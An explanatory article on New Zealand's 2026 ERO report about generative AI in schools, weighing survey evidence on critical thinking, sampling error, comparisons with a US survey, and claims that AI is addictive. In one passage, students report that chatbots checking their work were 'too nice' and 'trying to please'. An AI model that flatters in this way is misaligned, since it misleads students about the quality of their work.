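# The 2026 New Zealand report on AI in schools and students' critical thinking

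## What is the report, and how was its evidence gathered?

*Ready or not: How are schools responding to Artificial Intelligence?* is a national evaluation of how New Zealand schools use and manage generative artificial intelligence (AI). The Education Review Office (ERO), the government agency that reviews the country's schools, published it on 30 July 2026, after surveying nearly 4,000 students, teachers, school leaders and parents earlier in the year. ERO asked who uses AI and for what, which schools have rules, how often students break them, whether AI saves teachers time, and how people believe it affects learning.

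News readers could easily have missed most of that. The Otago Daily Times ran a story, tagged with the name of the public broadcaster RNZ, under the headline "‘It’s addictive’: AI ‘damaging’ critical thinking in schools, report finds". The word "addictive" came from one primary pupil. "Damaging" was based on a survey in which 57 percent of teachers told ERO that AI has had a negative effect on students' critical thinking.

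ERO's own press release, *Most NZ principals, teachers, students using AI* (2026), instead emphasised its call for a national framework and better guidance for teachers. The release doesn't use the phrase "critical thinking". It comes closest when David Ferguson, ERO's chief review officer, says that without consistent guidance AI "can also do the thinking for them". *AI Now Common in New Zealand Classrooms*, from the Māori news service Waatea News, followed ERO's emphasis and led on the framework. Two newsrooms therefore drew quite different stories from the same document, and whether the more alarming one is justified depends on what kind of evidence ERO collected.

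### The agency and the schools it reviews

ERO reviews individual schools, and its Education Evaluation Centre, Te Ihuwaka, also writes national reports on single topics. These reports combine research with advice to government, and this one ends with nine recommendations. Because of this advisory role, ERO mainly asked whether schools are handling AI well. The report covers the effects on students' thinking in the sixth of its seven parts, alongside the effects on teachers' workload. ERO consulted working groups with the Ministry of Education and the qualifications authority, a group of outside experts and a youth advisory group.

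New Zealand children start school at about five and can stay until Year 13, at about eighteen. In ERO's comparisons, "primary" includes intermediate schools and runs up to Year 8 (age 12 or 13), while "secondary" is broadly Years 9 to 13. In Years 11 to 13, students work towards the National Certificate of Educational Achievement (NCEA), the main school qualification. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) sets the assessment rules and forbids generative AI in external assessment, which means nationally run examinations and submissions. Schools set and mark internal assessments, which often run over several weeks, and whether students may use generative AI in them depends on the standard. Secondary teachers, unlike most primary teachers, therefore worry that a chatbot may have written work that counts towards a qualification.

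Schools are also self-managing, with boards that set their own policies within national guidance. The guidance on AI is loose. According to ERO, the Ministry first issued advice in 2023 and updated it in early 2026. In this advice, the Ministry neither requires schools to use AI nor tells them to avoid it. It does not list approved tools, and it encourages schools to write rules but does not require a formal policy.

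Schools have different rules for AI use, and any national figure on AI's apparent effects on students averages over them. ERO visited one primary school where traffic-light posters show pupils when they may use AI, and it heard from others where each teacher decides.

### What the words cover

ERO defines generative AI as tools that create new content such as text, images, video, music or code. Its questionnaire for school leaders in *AI in schools* used a broader definition, under which AI use may include software features that analyse data or reword text, so a principal who used a word processor to reword a paragraph would count as a user. ERO also found that younger students often encounter AI inside search engines and learning platforms, where they may not recognise it as AI. Some of the variation in reported use therefore probably reflects how each person understood the question.

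Critical thinking is harder to define, and ERO's main report gives no formal definition. In education, the term usually means questioning information, weighing evidence and reaching one's own reasoned judgement. That fits ERO's account of teachers' concerns fairly well. They feared students would take an AI answer instead of "generating ideas, evaluating information, or working through problems themselves".

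But generating ideas fits just as well under creative thinking, and working through problems under independent learning, and ERO asked about those two categories separately. Teachers may well have divided the categories differently. A survey question lets respondents decide what counts as critical thinking, whereas a test designer has to choose particular tasks, which other people can then inspect and criticise.

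### Whom ERO asked

ERO collected its data in Term 1 of 2026, from about the start of February to early April. The review covered students in Year 5 (about age nine) and above at English-medium state and state-integrated schools. State-integrated schools are mostly former private schools, many of them Catholic, that joined the public system and kept their religious or philosophical character. The review excluded fully private schools and Māori-medium schools. ERO did talk to students in Māori-medium units, who found the AI tools poor at te reo Māori, the Māori language.

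ERO surveyed 3,807 people, a total it rounds to "almost 4000": 1,587 students, 859 teachers, 472 leaders (ERO's word for principals and other senior staff) and 889 parents and whānau (a Māori word for extended family). Another 129 people took part in interviews and focus groups, and ERO's researchers visited eight schools. They also reviewed New Zealand and international literature and used administrative data about schools' use of AI. By comparison, an earlier New Zealand survey covered by RNZ (2025) included 147 pupils from four schools and 266 teachers.

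ERO asked about AI use for schoolwork, including homework. It excluded students' personal use outside school, such as conversations with companion chatbots, along with bullying and deepfakes. That is a sensible boundary for a school inspectorate, but if AI were changing how young people think mainly through personal use, teachers might notice the result while ERO's figures on use would not include the cause.

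The report's percentages come from its surveys. Where ERO writes "we heard", the evidence is usually from an interview, a focus group or a school visit, with no count of the people who made the point. This evidence helps explain why teachers worry, but it is poor for estimating how many do.

ERO described two of its eight schools at length as examples of good practice. Both are large, urban and in well-off communities, so a small rural school could not easily copy them.

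The body of the report is also a safer source for figures than the summaries. ERO's release and its list of key findings both put misuse of AI in assessments at one in five primary and two in five secondary students. In the body, those proportions are for everyday learning (19 and 38 percent), and the figures for assessments are 11 and 19 percent.

### Who answered, and who did not

The Education Review Office (ERO) publishes a technical appendix to the review, which makes the review much more open than many opinion polls. According to ERO's outline, the appendix has four parts: notes on the design and the sample achieved, the four questionnaires, the regression models, and survey tables in downloadable spreadsheets.

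ERO gives less detail in the main report. It does not state the response rate, which is the share of those invited who answered, or mention weighting, which adjusts results so that each group counts in proportion to its size in the population. It also omits an important figure, the split of respondents between primary and secondary schools.

An earlier ERO review, *Teaching our teachers* (2025), gives some idea of how ERO recruits survey respondents. For that study of teachers' professional learning, outside bodies helped circulate links to the surveys. The school boards' association emailed a link to 15,000 board members, and 1,005 board members answered, a response rate of at most about 7 percent. ERO may have recruited differently for the AI review, but people who answer a survey by following a link have to some extent selected themselves.

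The organisers of England's School and College Voice survey, by contrast, first drew a sample of named teachers and leaders, according to the *School and college voice technical report*. They then wrote to each person, sent reminder letters and emails, and weighted the results of later waves. People can still decline, but because the organisers know whom they asked, they can see which sorts of people are missing.

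### A worked example: the 57 percent

Suppose that the 859 teachers were a simple random sample of all the teachers ERO wanted to describe. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a proportion *p* among *n* people is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.57 and *n* = 859, the margin of error is 3.3 percentage points. The true share would then very probably be between about 54 and 60 percent, which is still a majority.

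Real samples include several teachers from the same school, who tend to agree more than strangers would because they share a principal, a policy and a set of students. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of respondents per school and ρ is how similar colleagues' answers are. In the 2025 review, 818 teachers came from 354 schools, about 2.3 per school. If the AI survey had the same pattern and ρ were 0.1 (a guess), the margin of error would grow only slightly, from 3.3 points to 3.5.

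The mix of teachers is more of a problem. Among primary teachers 41 percent reported harm to critical thinking, and among secondary teachers 72 percent did. The total therefore depends on how many of each are in it. If *s* is the primary share, then

41*s* + 72(1 − *s*) = 57, which gives *s* = 0.48.

So the published total matches a group in which slightly under half the teachers are from primary schools. If teachers' answers stayed the same but 60 percent were from primary schools, the total would be about 53. With 70 percent, it would be about 50.

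Because the published figures are rounded, anything from 45 to 52 percent would fit, but the answers on whether AI makes the job easier, whether the tools are reliable and whether AI harms creative thinking all imply a primary share of 47 or 48 percent. This share is the weight primary teachers carry in ERO's total, which could reflect who answered or a later adjustment. New Zealand employs more primary than secondary teachers, so a total weighted to match the workforce would probably be somewhat below 57 percent.

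The same arithmetic works for the other groups:

| Group | Survey responses | Primary share implied by ERO's percentages | Largest margin of error, if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,587 | about 64% | 2.5 points |
| Teachers | 859 | about 48% | 3.3 points |
| Leaders | 472 | about 75% | 4.5 points |
| Parents and whānau | 889 | about 46% | 3.3 points |

The student sample leans towards primary schools, while the teacher and parent samples lean slightly towards secondary schools. Only 21 percent of students said AI was harming their critical thinking, against 57 percent of teachers, but part of that gap arises because the student sample skews younger. Reweighting the students to match the teachers' mix of primary and secondary schools would raise the student figure to about 24 percent, narrowing the gap from 36 percentage points to about 33.

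ERO sometimes reports a percentage of leaders as a percentage of schools, as when it writes that 24 percent of primary schools have a policy on teachers' use of AI. The two percentages match only if each school supplied one leader, or if schools with several respondents happen to resemble the rest. In the 2025 review, 667 leaders came from 556 schools, so some schools supplied more than one.

Weighting can correct a sample in which some groups are over- or under-represented. Ecorys' *Annex 1 Survey sampling June 2022* (2022), a note on a poll of about 5,500 teachers in England, shows the standard approach. The analysts weighted the answers so that the sample reflected the national population of teachers. Weighting cannot easily correct for people's opinions affecting whether they replied, because nobody knows the opinions of those who did not reply.

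Differences in who chooses to respond can have a large effect. If teachers who think AI harms critical thinking were one and a half times as likely to fill in the survey as those who do not, a true figure of 47 percent would show up as 57. If teachers who do not think so were the more likely to respond, by the same factor, a reported 57 percent would mean a true figure of about 67. Neither possibility is obviously more likely, and both errors are about three times the textbook margin of error.

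The difference between school types is more reliable. If the samples were random, the 31-point gap between secondary and primary teachers would have a margin of error of roughly 6 points, and only very odd response patterns could account for all of it. Fox's *Teachers say critical thinking among students is declining due to AI use* reports a similar gap in England, where 66 percent of secondary teachers surveyed by the National Education Union saw a decline, against 28 percent of primary teachers. Comparing the two countries within each school type makes more sense than comparing their national totals. It is arguably better to quote ERO's separate figures, 41 percent for primary teachers and 72 percent for secondary teachers, and to treat the overall 57 percent as a convenient summary.

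### Perceived effects and measured effects

The larger limit is that ERO collected *perceived effects*, meaning what people say AI has done to students, and it introduces its chapter on learning in those terms. This limit would remain even if every teacher in New Zealand had replied. A *measured effect* is a change in what students can do, found by testing them. ERO did not test students' reasoning for the review, follow any group of students over time, or compare the reasoning of students who use AI with that of similar students who do not.

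The surveys can show what people admit to doing and what they believe, and both are worth knowing. If 72 percent of secondary teachers think AI is harming their students' thinking, that belief will affect how they teach and what they ask of government, whether or not it is correct.

To answer the question properly, a teacher has to remember accurately how students of the same age reasoned before chatbots arrived. She then has to separate the effect of AI from everything else that has changed since, including phones, the disruption of the pandemic and a new curriculum. This is harder in February and March, when many teachers have known their classes for only a few weeks, so a good number probably answered from memories of the year before.

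Teachers read students' work every week and are well placed to notice when an essay doesn't match the student who wrote it. One told ERO that students who had relied on AI would often "crumble" under follow-up questions. This is worrying, but it concerns what students failed to learn from a particular piece of work. To support the further claim that AI made those students weaker thinkers, one would need some way of knowing how they would have turned out without it.

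In September 2026, the European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026) summarised a research review that found, among other things, that AI can improve students' performance without necessarily improving their learning. For example, a student can hand in a better essay but understand less of it. Results achieved with AI are therefore weak evidence of whether AI helps or harms critical thinking. Stronger evidence would come from comparing how students reason after AI is taken away with how students who never had it reason.

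ERO also ran regression models, which look for links between answers while holding other factors steady, but these have the same limit. For example, primary teachers who plan lessons with AI are three times as likely as others to say it makes their job easier. Planning with AI may save them time, or teachers who already find AI handy may be more likely to plan with it. Each teacher answered both questions on the same form, so the models cannot show which came first. The same caution applies to the links ERO reports between how students use AI and what they think it has done to their thinking.

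One phrase in ERO's summary goes beyond the data. The last of its sixteen key findings is that more than half of teachers report concerns about the effect of "current, unplanned use" on critical thinking. ERO uses "unplanned" for schools that leave AI largely to individual teachers, and readers may infer that better planning would remove the harm. That may be true, and it would support the national framework ERO goes on to recommend. But ERO would have to show at least that teachers in schools with a deliberate approach report less harm than teachers elsewhere, and the main report doesn't make that comparison.

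## What does the report find about students' critical thinking?

Among those who answered ERO's survey, 57 percent of teachers said AI has had a negative effect on students' critical thinking, as did 34 percent of parents and whānau. Of the students, 21 percent reported a negative effect on their own critical thinking.

Because the student sample leans more towards primary schools than the teacher sample does, it is fairer to compare primary with primary and secondary with secondary:

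| Effect of AI on students' critical thinking (percent) | Worse | Better | No change or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary teachers | 41 | 18 | 41 |
| Primary parents and whānau | 35 | 13 | 52 |
| Primary students | about 15 | about 19 | 66 |
| Secondary teachers | 72 | 12 | 16 |
| Secondary parents and whānau | 33 | 19 | 48 |
| Secondary students | 32 | 18 | 50 |

The two approximate figures come from arithmetic. A third of primary students told ERO that AI had made no difference and another third were unsure, which leaves 34 percent who saw a change. If 64 percent of the student sample was in primary school, the primary share saying "worse", *x*, has to satisfy

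0.64*x* + 0.36 × 32 = 21,

so *x* is about 15, and about 19 percent said "better". (ERO's summary report has 71 percent for secondary teachers where the full report has 72, presumably a rounding slip.)

Teachers were more likely than students to say AI had harmed critical thinking, by 26 percentage points in primary schools and 40 in secondary schools. Among those in secondary schools who saw a change, 64 percent of students and 86 percent of teachers said it was for the worse. The two groups differed much more over whether AI had any effect. Half of secondary students said there was no change or that they were unsure, compared with 16 percent of their teachers. Primary students were the only group in which slightly more people saw improvement than harm.

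The answers from parents and whānau are harder to interpret. The share who answered negatively is almost the same at both levels, 35 and 33 percent, while the teachers' share rises by 31 points between primary and secondary. If AI harmed far more teenagers than younger children, one might expect parents to notice some of the harm, but parents of teenagers may also see less of their children's homework.

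### Asking students about themselves

Some of the gap arises because ERO asked students about their own thinking but asked teachers about students in general.

If a secondary teacher had 100 students who matched the survey exactly, AI would have made 32 of them worse at critical thinking and 18 better, and the other 50 would be unchanged or unsure. A teacher who judged the overall effect correctly would report that it was negative. If every teacher had the same mix of students and judged it equally well, 100 percent of teachers would report harm, although AI had harmed only 32 percent of students. The teachers' figure of 72 percent and the students' figure of 32 percent could therefore both be accurate, and the teachers' figure does not mean that AI has harmed 72 percent of students.

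The published percentages also show the direction of the change teachers reported, but not its size. A teacher who has noticed a little laziness in a few essays counts the same as one who thinks a whole year group has stopped reasoning.

People also tend to believe that outside influences affect others more than themselves, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Some of the students ERO interviewed made comments that fit this pattern. One secondary student, quoted in ERO's summary, described using AI for inspiration, then added, "I know students who use it as a crutch". A primary student said of people who use AI "heaps" that "they just don't learn to write well". If ERO had asked students about their classmates, the figure might well have been much higher than 21 percent.

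### The American survey

An American survey of students got a much higher figure. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, reported that 67 percent of students in December 2025 agreed that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up from 54 percent in February 2025. The sample was 1,214 people aged 12 to 29, according to MeriTalk SLG's *AI use for homework jumps, schools urged to clarify rules*.

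The share of students who were worried was three times as high in RAND's American survey as in ERO's New Zealand one, but RAND included college students and ERO included nine-year-olds. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) gives the American results by level: 68 percent in middle school, 65 percent in high school and 70 percent in college. The closest comparison is between American high school students, at 65 percent, and New Zealand secondary students, at 32 percent, which still leaves a difference of 33 points.

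The wording of the question probably explains much of the rest. Press accounts differ on what RAND asked. Prothero wrote of students' concern that AI is eroding "their" skills, which sounds like a question about their own thinking, whereas MeriTalk SLG described a general statement that increased AI use for schoolwork harms critical thinking.

A breakdown in eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026) makes the general reading much more likely. It shows that 78 percent of students who did not use AI agreed, compared with 60 percent of those who did. Students who don't use AI for homework can't be describing its effect on their own reasoning, so they must be giving their opinion of AI or of their classmates.

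The answer options also affect the comparison. RAND's students agreed or disagreed with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements put to them. ERO's students could say that AI had made things better, worse or no different, or that they were unsure. Of the ERO secondary students who answered better or worse, 64 percent answered worse, almost exactly RAND's figure for high schools. The match may be partly luck, because the same calculation for primary students gives only about 44 percent, well below the 68 percent in American middle schools (though ERO's primary students are mostly younger).

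Timing is unlikely to explain the difference, since the American figure was rising and ERO asked its questions two to four months later. Differences between the two countries might explain some of it. Someone would have to ask the same students both questions to separate the effect of those differences from the effect of the wording.

If the wording explanation is mostly right, it may also help explain the gap between New Zealand students and teachers. RAND's general statement is closer to what ERO asked teachers than to what it asked students, and American high school students' responses to it (65 percent) were similar to New Zealand secondary teachers' responses to their question (72 percent). Teenagers may be nearly as pessimistic as their teachers about AI's effect on students in general, but less pessimistic about its effect on themselves.

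The 67 percent figure does not measure harm. Prothero reported that the share of middle school students who were concerned rose from 48 to 68 percent in ten months. Reasoning skills could hardly have declined that fast across a country, and students had more likely heard more warnings. Heather Schwartz of RAND told Prothero that believing AI harms your critical thinking "isn't proof that it's harming your critical thinking", although she thinks early studies point towards a problem.

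### Who is better placed to judge?

ERO suggests that the effects "may not always be visible to those using the tools". This is plausible, because a student who has relied on a chatbot since Year 9 can't know how well she would reason now if she hadn't, and her essays still come out fine. Her teacher can at least question her and compare her with earlier students. Younger children may also not understand the question, and a third of primary students said they were unsure.

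In ERO's interviews and focus groups, some students called AI an "easy way out" and a "crutch", and some worried about relying on it while their thinking skills were still developing.

There are also good reasons to think teachers overestimate the harm, because they see bad uses of AI far more easily than good ones. A pasted paragraph stands out, but a teacher is unlikely to notice that a student argued with a chatbot for half an hour before writing her own essay. Secondary teachers also have to check that assessed work is the student's own, so they look for pasted paragraphs. This may explain part of the difference between secondary and primary teachers, and it fits the flat results for parents. It can't explain all of the difference, though, because the share of students reporting harm to themselves also doubles between primary and secondary.

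Teachers may also mistake which came first, the weak reasoning or the AI use. One teacher told ERO that struggling students are the most inclined to use AI, and that this makes the problem worse. That may well be true, but if students who already found reasoning difficult are the ones who turn to AI, a teacher will see weak reasoning and heavy AI use in the same students even if AI has had no effect on them.

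*Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (Gaines, 2026) reports a poll by the broadcaster NPR and the polling company Ipsos in which a majority of American teachers also worried that AI makes it harder for students to learn to think for themselves, though many used it to save time. The concern is therefore less likely to come mainly from New Zealand's loose national guidance. But the poll adds little evidence that the concern is correct, because teachers in both countries see students from the same position and would tend to make the same mistakes.

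Neither group can say much about the size of the effect. But secondary teachers, parents and students all lean towards "worse", and since they tend to miss different things, their agreement is some evidence that the effect is negative.

### Creative thinking and independent learning

If teachers simply disliked AI, they would probably have marked it down on everything. ERO asked about two other skills, and the answers show that they did not:

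| Effect of AI (percent) | Creative thinking: worse | Creative thinking: better | Independent learning: worse | Independent learning: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary teachers | 41 | 23 | 17 | 43 |
| Secondary teachers | 66 | 19 | 30 | 49 |
| All teachers | 54 | 21 | 24 | 46 |
| Primary parents and whānau | 29 | 13 | 26 | 23 |
| Secondary parents and whānau | 28 | 23 | 25 | 33 |
| All students | 21 | 24 | 16 | 26 |

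Teachers' views of AI's effect on creative thinking were similar to their views of its effect on critical thinking. About twice as many teachers thought AI benefited independent learning as thought it harmed it. Secondary teachers were the most negative group about critical thinking but the most positive about independent learning. This gives their concern about critical thinking more weight, since it seems to be specific to that skill.

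The meaning of "independent" may explain how a student could become a better independent learner but a worse thinker. ERO heard that AI helps students understand content and fill gaps in teaching, and that secondary students turn to it when a teacher hasn't given them enough material. These students depend less on the teacher, but teachers and students also worried about how they would manage where AI isn't available. A teacher who saw a student relying less on her and more on a chatbot could reasonably report that the student's independent learning had improved and her critical thinking had worsened. Some secondary leaders feared that students were passing subjects without developing the underlying skills, though they thought it might be too early to know the long-term effects.

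About 24 percent of primary students said AI had made them better at creative thinking and 15 percent said worse, while their teachers and parents leaned clearly towards "worse". Secondary students also leaned negative, with 33 percent saying "worse" and 23 percent "better". Half of primary students use AI to make music and images, compared with 31 percent of secondary students. ERO suggests that students may be enjoying how easily they can produce things, without building the underlying skills. That explanation is reasonable, but ERO didn't test it. Some primary students were also critical, telling ERO that people use AI because they can't be bothered to think of an idea.

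One pair of figures on independent learning looks wrong. The report says that 22 percent of secondary students reported positive effects and 33 percent negative effects, and that they reported both more often than primary students did. But across all students, 26 percent reported positive effects and 16 percent negative, so the primary shares would be about 28 percent positive and 6 percent negative. That contradicts the claim that secondary students reported positive effects more often. If the report swapped the two secondary figures, the primary shares would be about 22 percent positive and 13 percent negative, and the claim would be true.

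The correct figures are probably 33 percent positive and 22 percent negative, which would mean that more secondary students think AI is helping them as independent learners than think it is hurting them. Anyone quoting the result should first check it against ERO's survey tables.

### Does it depend on what students use AI for?

ERO's main message about learning is that the kind of use matters. It rests on links between what people said AI was used for and what they said it had done. For critical thinking, the links were these:

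- Secondary students who use AI to check their work, or to generate ideas, were more than twice as likely as other students to say it had improved their critical thinking.
- Secondary teachers whose students use AI for problem solving were more likely to report better critical thinking.
- Primary teachers were more likely to report better critical thinking if their students used AI for problem solving or to make information more accessible.
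- At neither level did ERO find a single type of use that went with more harm.

Only 18 percent of secondary students said AI had improved their critical thinking at all. The roughly 66 percent who use AI to check their work were more than twice as likely as the rest to report an improvement, but most of them did not report one. If they were exactly twice as likely, about 22 percent of them reported an improvement, compared with about 11 percent of the others.

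Even that difference could appear if checking work did nothing at all. ERO compared these students with "students who don't use it for this", and that group may include students who don't use AI for anything, who make up 18 percent of secondary students. Suppose that none of the non-users said AI had improved their thinking, and that all the users were equally likely to say so, whatever they used it for. To produce the overall 18 percent, about 22 percent of users must have said it. Everyone who checks work with AI is a user, so their rate is 22 percent. The remaining 34 percent of students consist of 16 percent who use AI for other things and 18 percent who never use it, so their combined rate is

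22 × 16/34 ≈ 10 percent.

Students who check their work would appear more than twice as likely to report an improvement, even if checking had no benefit. The same calculation for generating ideas, which 63 percent of secondary students do with AI, gives a ratio of just under two. This explanation fails if ERO left non-users out of its models.

Other explanations would remain. For example, students who already think carefully may be more likely to have their work checked. ERO heard that students with stronger literacy use AI in more sophisticated ways, while weaker readers may let it do the task for them.

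A favourable view of AI may also lead students to use it more. Prothero reported that, in the RAND survey, students who weren't worried about their critical thinking and whose schools allowed AI used it more heavily for schoolwork.

Secondary students told ERO that AI was unreliable for checking work because it was "too nice" and "trying to please". If a chatbot keeps praising a student's work, she could easily conclude that her thinking has improved. Students also described using AI to find out how to get higher grades, which may take some critical thinking or very little.

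The two student links are also statistically weaker than some of the others. Both are significant at p < 0.05, meaning that a link this strong would appear less than one time in twenty if there were no real link. Researchers who test many uses against several outcomes should expect a few such results by chance. The secondary teachers' link with problem solving is significant at a stricter level (p < 0.01), but only 12 percent of secondary teachers, roughly 54 people, reported improvement.

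The failure to find a harmful type of use is just as inconclusive. When 72 percent of secondary teachers report harm, little variation is left for the type of use to explain. The categories are also very broad. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway (2026)*, a comment on the RAND survey from the University of Virginia, notes that using ChatGPT to brainstorm a research question is different from using it to avoid learning how to formulate one. Both would count as generating ideas in ERO's survey. According to the same comment, RAND's researchers recommend that schools distinguish "cognitive offloading", in which AI does the thinking, from "cognitive augmentation", in which it helps a student think harder. ERO's categories describe tasks, and a student can do either in almost any of them.

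### Finding 16 and the headline

In Finding 16, its last key finding, ERO sums up these results by saying that students and teachers report better effects when students use AI to generate ideas, solve problems and check work, "rather than to produce work for them".

ERO's survey results support the first half of the contrast in Finding 16, as a statement about what people report, but give much less support to the second. Secondary teachers who said their students use AI for writing support were more than twice as likely to report harm to creative thinking, which fits the second half. But secondary students who use AI for writing essays, one of the clearest cases of producing work in the survey, were more than twice as likely to say it had improved their creative thinking. No use of AI was associated with reported harm to critical thinking. The contrast therefore comes largely from interviews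 and focus groups, where ERO heard the same worry from every group it spoke to. It may still be correct, and it is a sensible thing to tell a class.

ERO's wording also varies in strength. In the body of the report, teachers "report that AI has had a negative effect". In Finding 16 they "report concerns", and the executive summary refers to concerns about "potential negative impacts". The summaries are milder than the survey, because a teacher who ticked a box saying that AI has made critical thinking worse reported more than a concern.

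ERO makes stronger claims elsewhere. Finding 16 opens with the causal claim that how students use AI "shapes the impact on their learning". In its summary, ERO explains the higher level of concern in secondary schools as "reflecting both amount and kinds of use", although it found no kind of use associated with harm to critical thinking. In ERO's press release, David Ferguson warned that without consistent guidance "students bypass learning entirely".

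The Otago Daily Times headline used the words "damaging" and "report finds", which presented teachers' beliefs as something ERO had established. Replacing "report finds" with "most teachers say" would have fixed the main problem. The headline also left out that most parents and students did not report harm, and that teachers saw a benefit to independent learning. But the newspaper didn't invent the concern, and ERO's own statements about cause are sometimes nearly as loose.

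## Is students' use of AI addictive?

A primary pupil told ERO, "It's addictive, if you use it once then you just can't stop using it," and the Otago Daily Times used the word "addictive" in its headline. The pupil said they could think independently up to a point but had to use AI for anything more in depth: "I can't think that deep." ERO did not measure addiction and made no finding about it.

ERO quotes the remark in Part 4 of its report, in a passage on students who use AI for learning in ways they know they shouldn't. ERO doesn't discuss the remark or mention addiction in any of its sixteen key findings. It also doesn't say how often the pupil used AI or how old the pupil was, though the primary pupils in the review were roughly nine to thirteen.

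Besides the students who called AI a "crutch", some secondary students told ERO they worried about becoming dependent on it, and older pupils at one primary school worried about using it "too much". Some primary pupils said they lacked the energy to be creative because they were getting used to AI doing the work. Parents and whānau worried about overuse and "unhealthy attachment", and said AI can't replace human connection. ERO doesn't say how many people made any of these comments.

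The parents were worried about attachment, while the students mostly had schoolwork in mind. Attachment is more likely to develop in private conversations with a chatbot, and ERO's review did not cover personal use outside school. The New Zealand Council for Educational Research did ask about that use for *Generative artificial intelligence in Aotearoa New Zealand primary schools*. Pupils reported using AI more outside school than inside, and some chatted with it "like a friend". If unhealthy attachments are forming, ERO's survey would mostly have missed them.

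### What addiction would require

There is no official diagnosis of AI addiction. The closest model is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization (WHO) includes in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases. TechRadar's *World Health Organization officially classifies 'gaming disorder' as an illness* explained that it is listed with gambling disorder under disorders due to addictive behaviours.

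WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives three features of the disorder:

- impaired control over gaming
- increasing priority for gaming, until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities
- continuing or escalating despite negative consequences.

The pattern must also significantly impair a person's family, social, school or working life, and would normally have been evident for at least a year. WHO says studies suggest that only a small proportion of people who play games have gaming disorder.

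The pupil's first sentence seems to fit impaired control, but "can't stop" could mean either that the pupil had tried to stop and failed or only that AI was too handy to give up. The rest of the remark favours the second reading, because the pupil apparently turned to AI only when the work got hard. According to Christina Vogt's summary of the criteria on the medical website Consultant360, impaired control covers when a person starts, how often and how long they play, and whether they can stop, but the pupil mentioned only the last of these.

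The remark contains nothing about whether students give AI priority over other activities. For that to be true, AI would have to be crowding out friends, sport, sleep or hobbies, and a pupil who uses it to finish homework faster may have more time for all of them.

It is harder to judge whether the pupil kept using AI despite harm. The pupil did keep using it, and being unable to think deeply is certainly a harm if AI caused it. But the pupil didn't say that AI was the cause, and a child who had always found long tasks difficult could have said the same thing. It is also unclear whether the pupil's school or home life had suffered, or for how long.

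The remark arguably meets one of the three criteria and possibly a second. It would give a clinician good reason to ask more questions, but no basis for a diagnosis.

### Habit, reliance and lost confidence

People use "addictive" loosely, and the pupil may have meant something else. Imagining that a school blocks AI for a month helps to separate the possible meanings.

If a student with a habit of using AI lost access to it, she would keep trying to open the chatbot, feel annoyed, and adjust. One secondary student told ERO that using AI was "totally normalised, you don't really even think about using it", which sounds like a habit. A student who relies on AI as a tool would work more slowly or less well without it, as an accountant would without a spreadsheet. That may not matter in an office, but the work a student gives to AI is often what she is at school to learn.

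A student who has lost confidence would believe she couldn't do the work, and might then discover that she could. An addicted student would be distressed and preoccupied, and would probably look for ways around the block even when this meant giving up something she cared about.

These can overlap, but "I can't think that deep" sounds most like lost confidence, or like reliance by someone who actually lacks the skill. Taking AI away might be enough to break a habit, but a child who believes she can't think deeply also needs tasks she can manage and help with them.

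### Measuring dependence on AI

*Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent studies, surveyed students in Grades 4 to 9 at 72 schools in the Chinese city of Wenzhou in March 2025. Of the 40,120 students who returned questionnaires, nearly half had never used generative AI. The researchers analysed answers from 19,484 students who had used it, whose average age was 12.

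The questions were adapted from a smartphone addiction scale. Students rated eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), for a total between 8 and 32. Topics included failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, physical discomfort, worse academic performance, distress at losing access to AI, discomfort without it, and growing use.

About 38 percent of these students strongly disagreed with every statement, the lowest possible score, so "if you use it once then you just can't stop" is not true of everyone. A statistical method that sorts people by their pattern of answers put 7.2 percent of these students in a high-scoring group. Only about half of all the students had ever used AI, so that group is roughly 4 percent of everyone who returned a questionnaire.

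Wang and colleagues say the size of this group should not be read as the number of addicted students, because they had no independent evidence, such as a clinical interview, that the high scorers were impaired. They also cite an earlier study of adolescents that put problematic use at 17 percent in one round and 24 percent in the next, using a cut-off that nobody had properly validated. The range of estimates, from 7 to 24 percent, probably reflects the choice of scale and cut-off at least as much as differences among the students.

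High scorers also tended to report more depression, anxiety and insomnia. The correlation with depressive symptoms was 0.40, so the two scores share about 16 percent of their variation. The strongest correlation, 0.41, was with a measure of addiction to short videos. Some students may find it hard to control their use of any app, in which case AI is not the main problem. Students were surveyed only once, so the survey can't show whether unhappy students turn to AI or heavy use makes students unhappy.

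*Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* (2026) used a different set of eight items, including loss of control, failed attempts to cut down, academic avoidance, emotional dependence and "reduced independent thinking". The New Zealand pupil's remark would count towards several of these. It would count towards one item at most on the Wenzhou scale, because none of its statements is about being unable to think without AI. The same child could therefore appear dependent on one scale but not on the other.

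*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026), a clinical review, counts at least seven scales for problematic chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies. Another recent scale for undergraduates, from *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* (2026), is closer to WHO's criteria because it covers both loss of control and prioritisation.

### Do the scales turn frequent use into an illness?

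Critics object that many of these scales can't distinguish students who depend on AI from those who find it useful. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies, more than half of them of university students, and found that this problem was common. One study of dependence included the statement "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", which many people could agree with even if their AI use caused them no problems. Dagnino and colleagues compare much of this behaviour to relying on calculators or search engines. They also argue that researchers who borrow their criteria from gambling or gaming assume that heavy AI use works like an addiction, when they should be testing whether it does.

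Frequent use is an especially poor sign of illness when almost everyone uses AI. The *Gen AI Survey 2026* (2026), by the higher education think tank HEPI, polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK. Of these, 95 percent used AI in at least one way, and 94 percent used it to help with assessed work.

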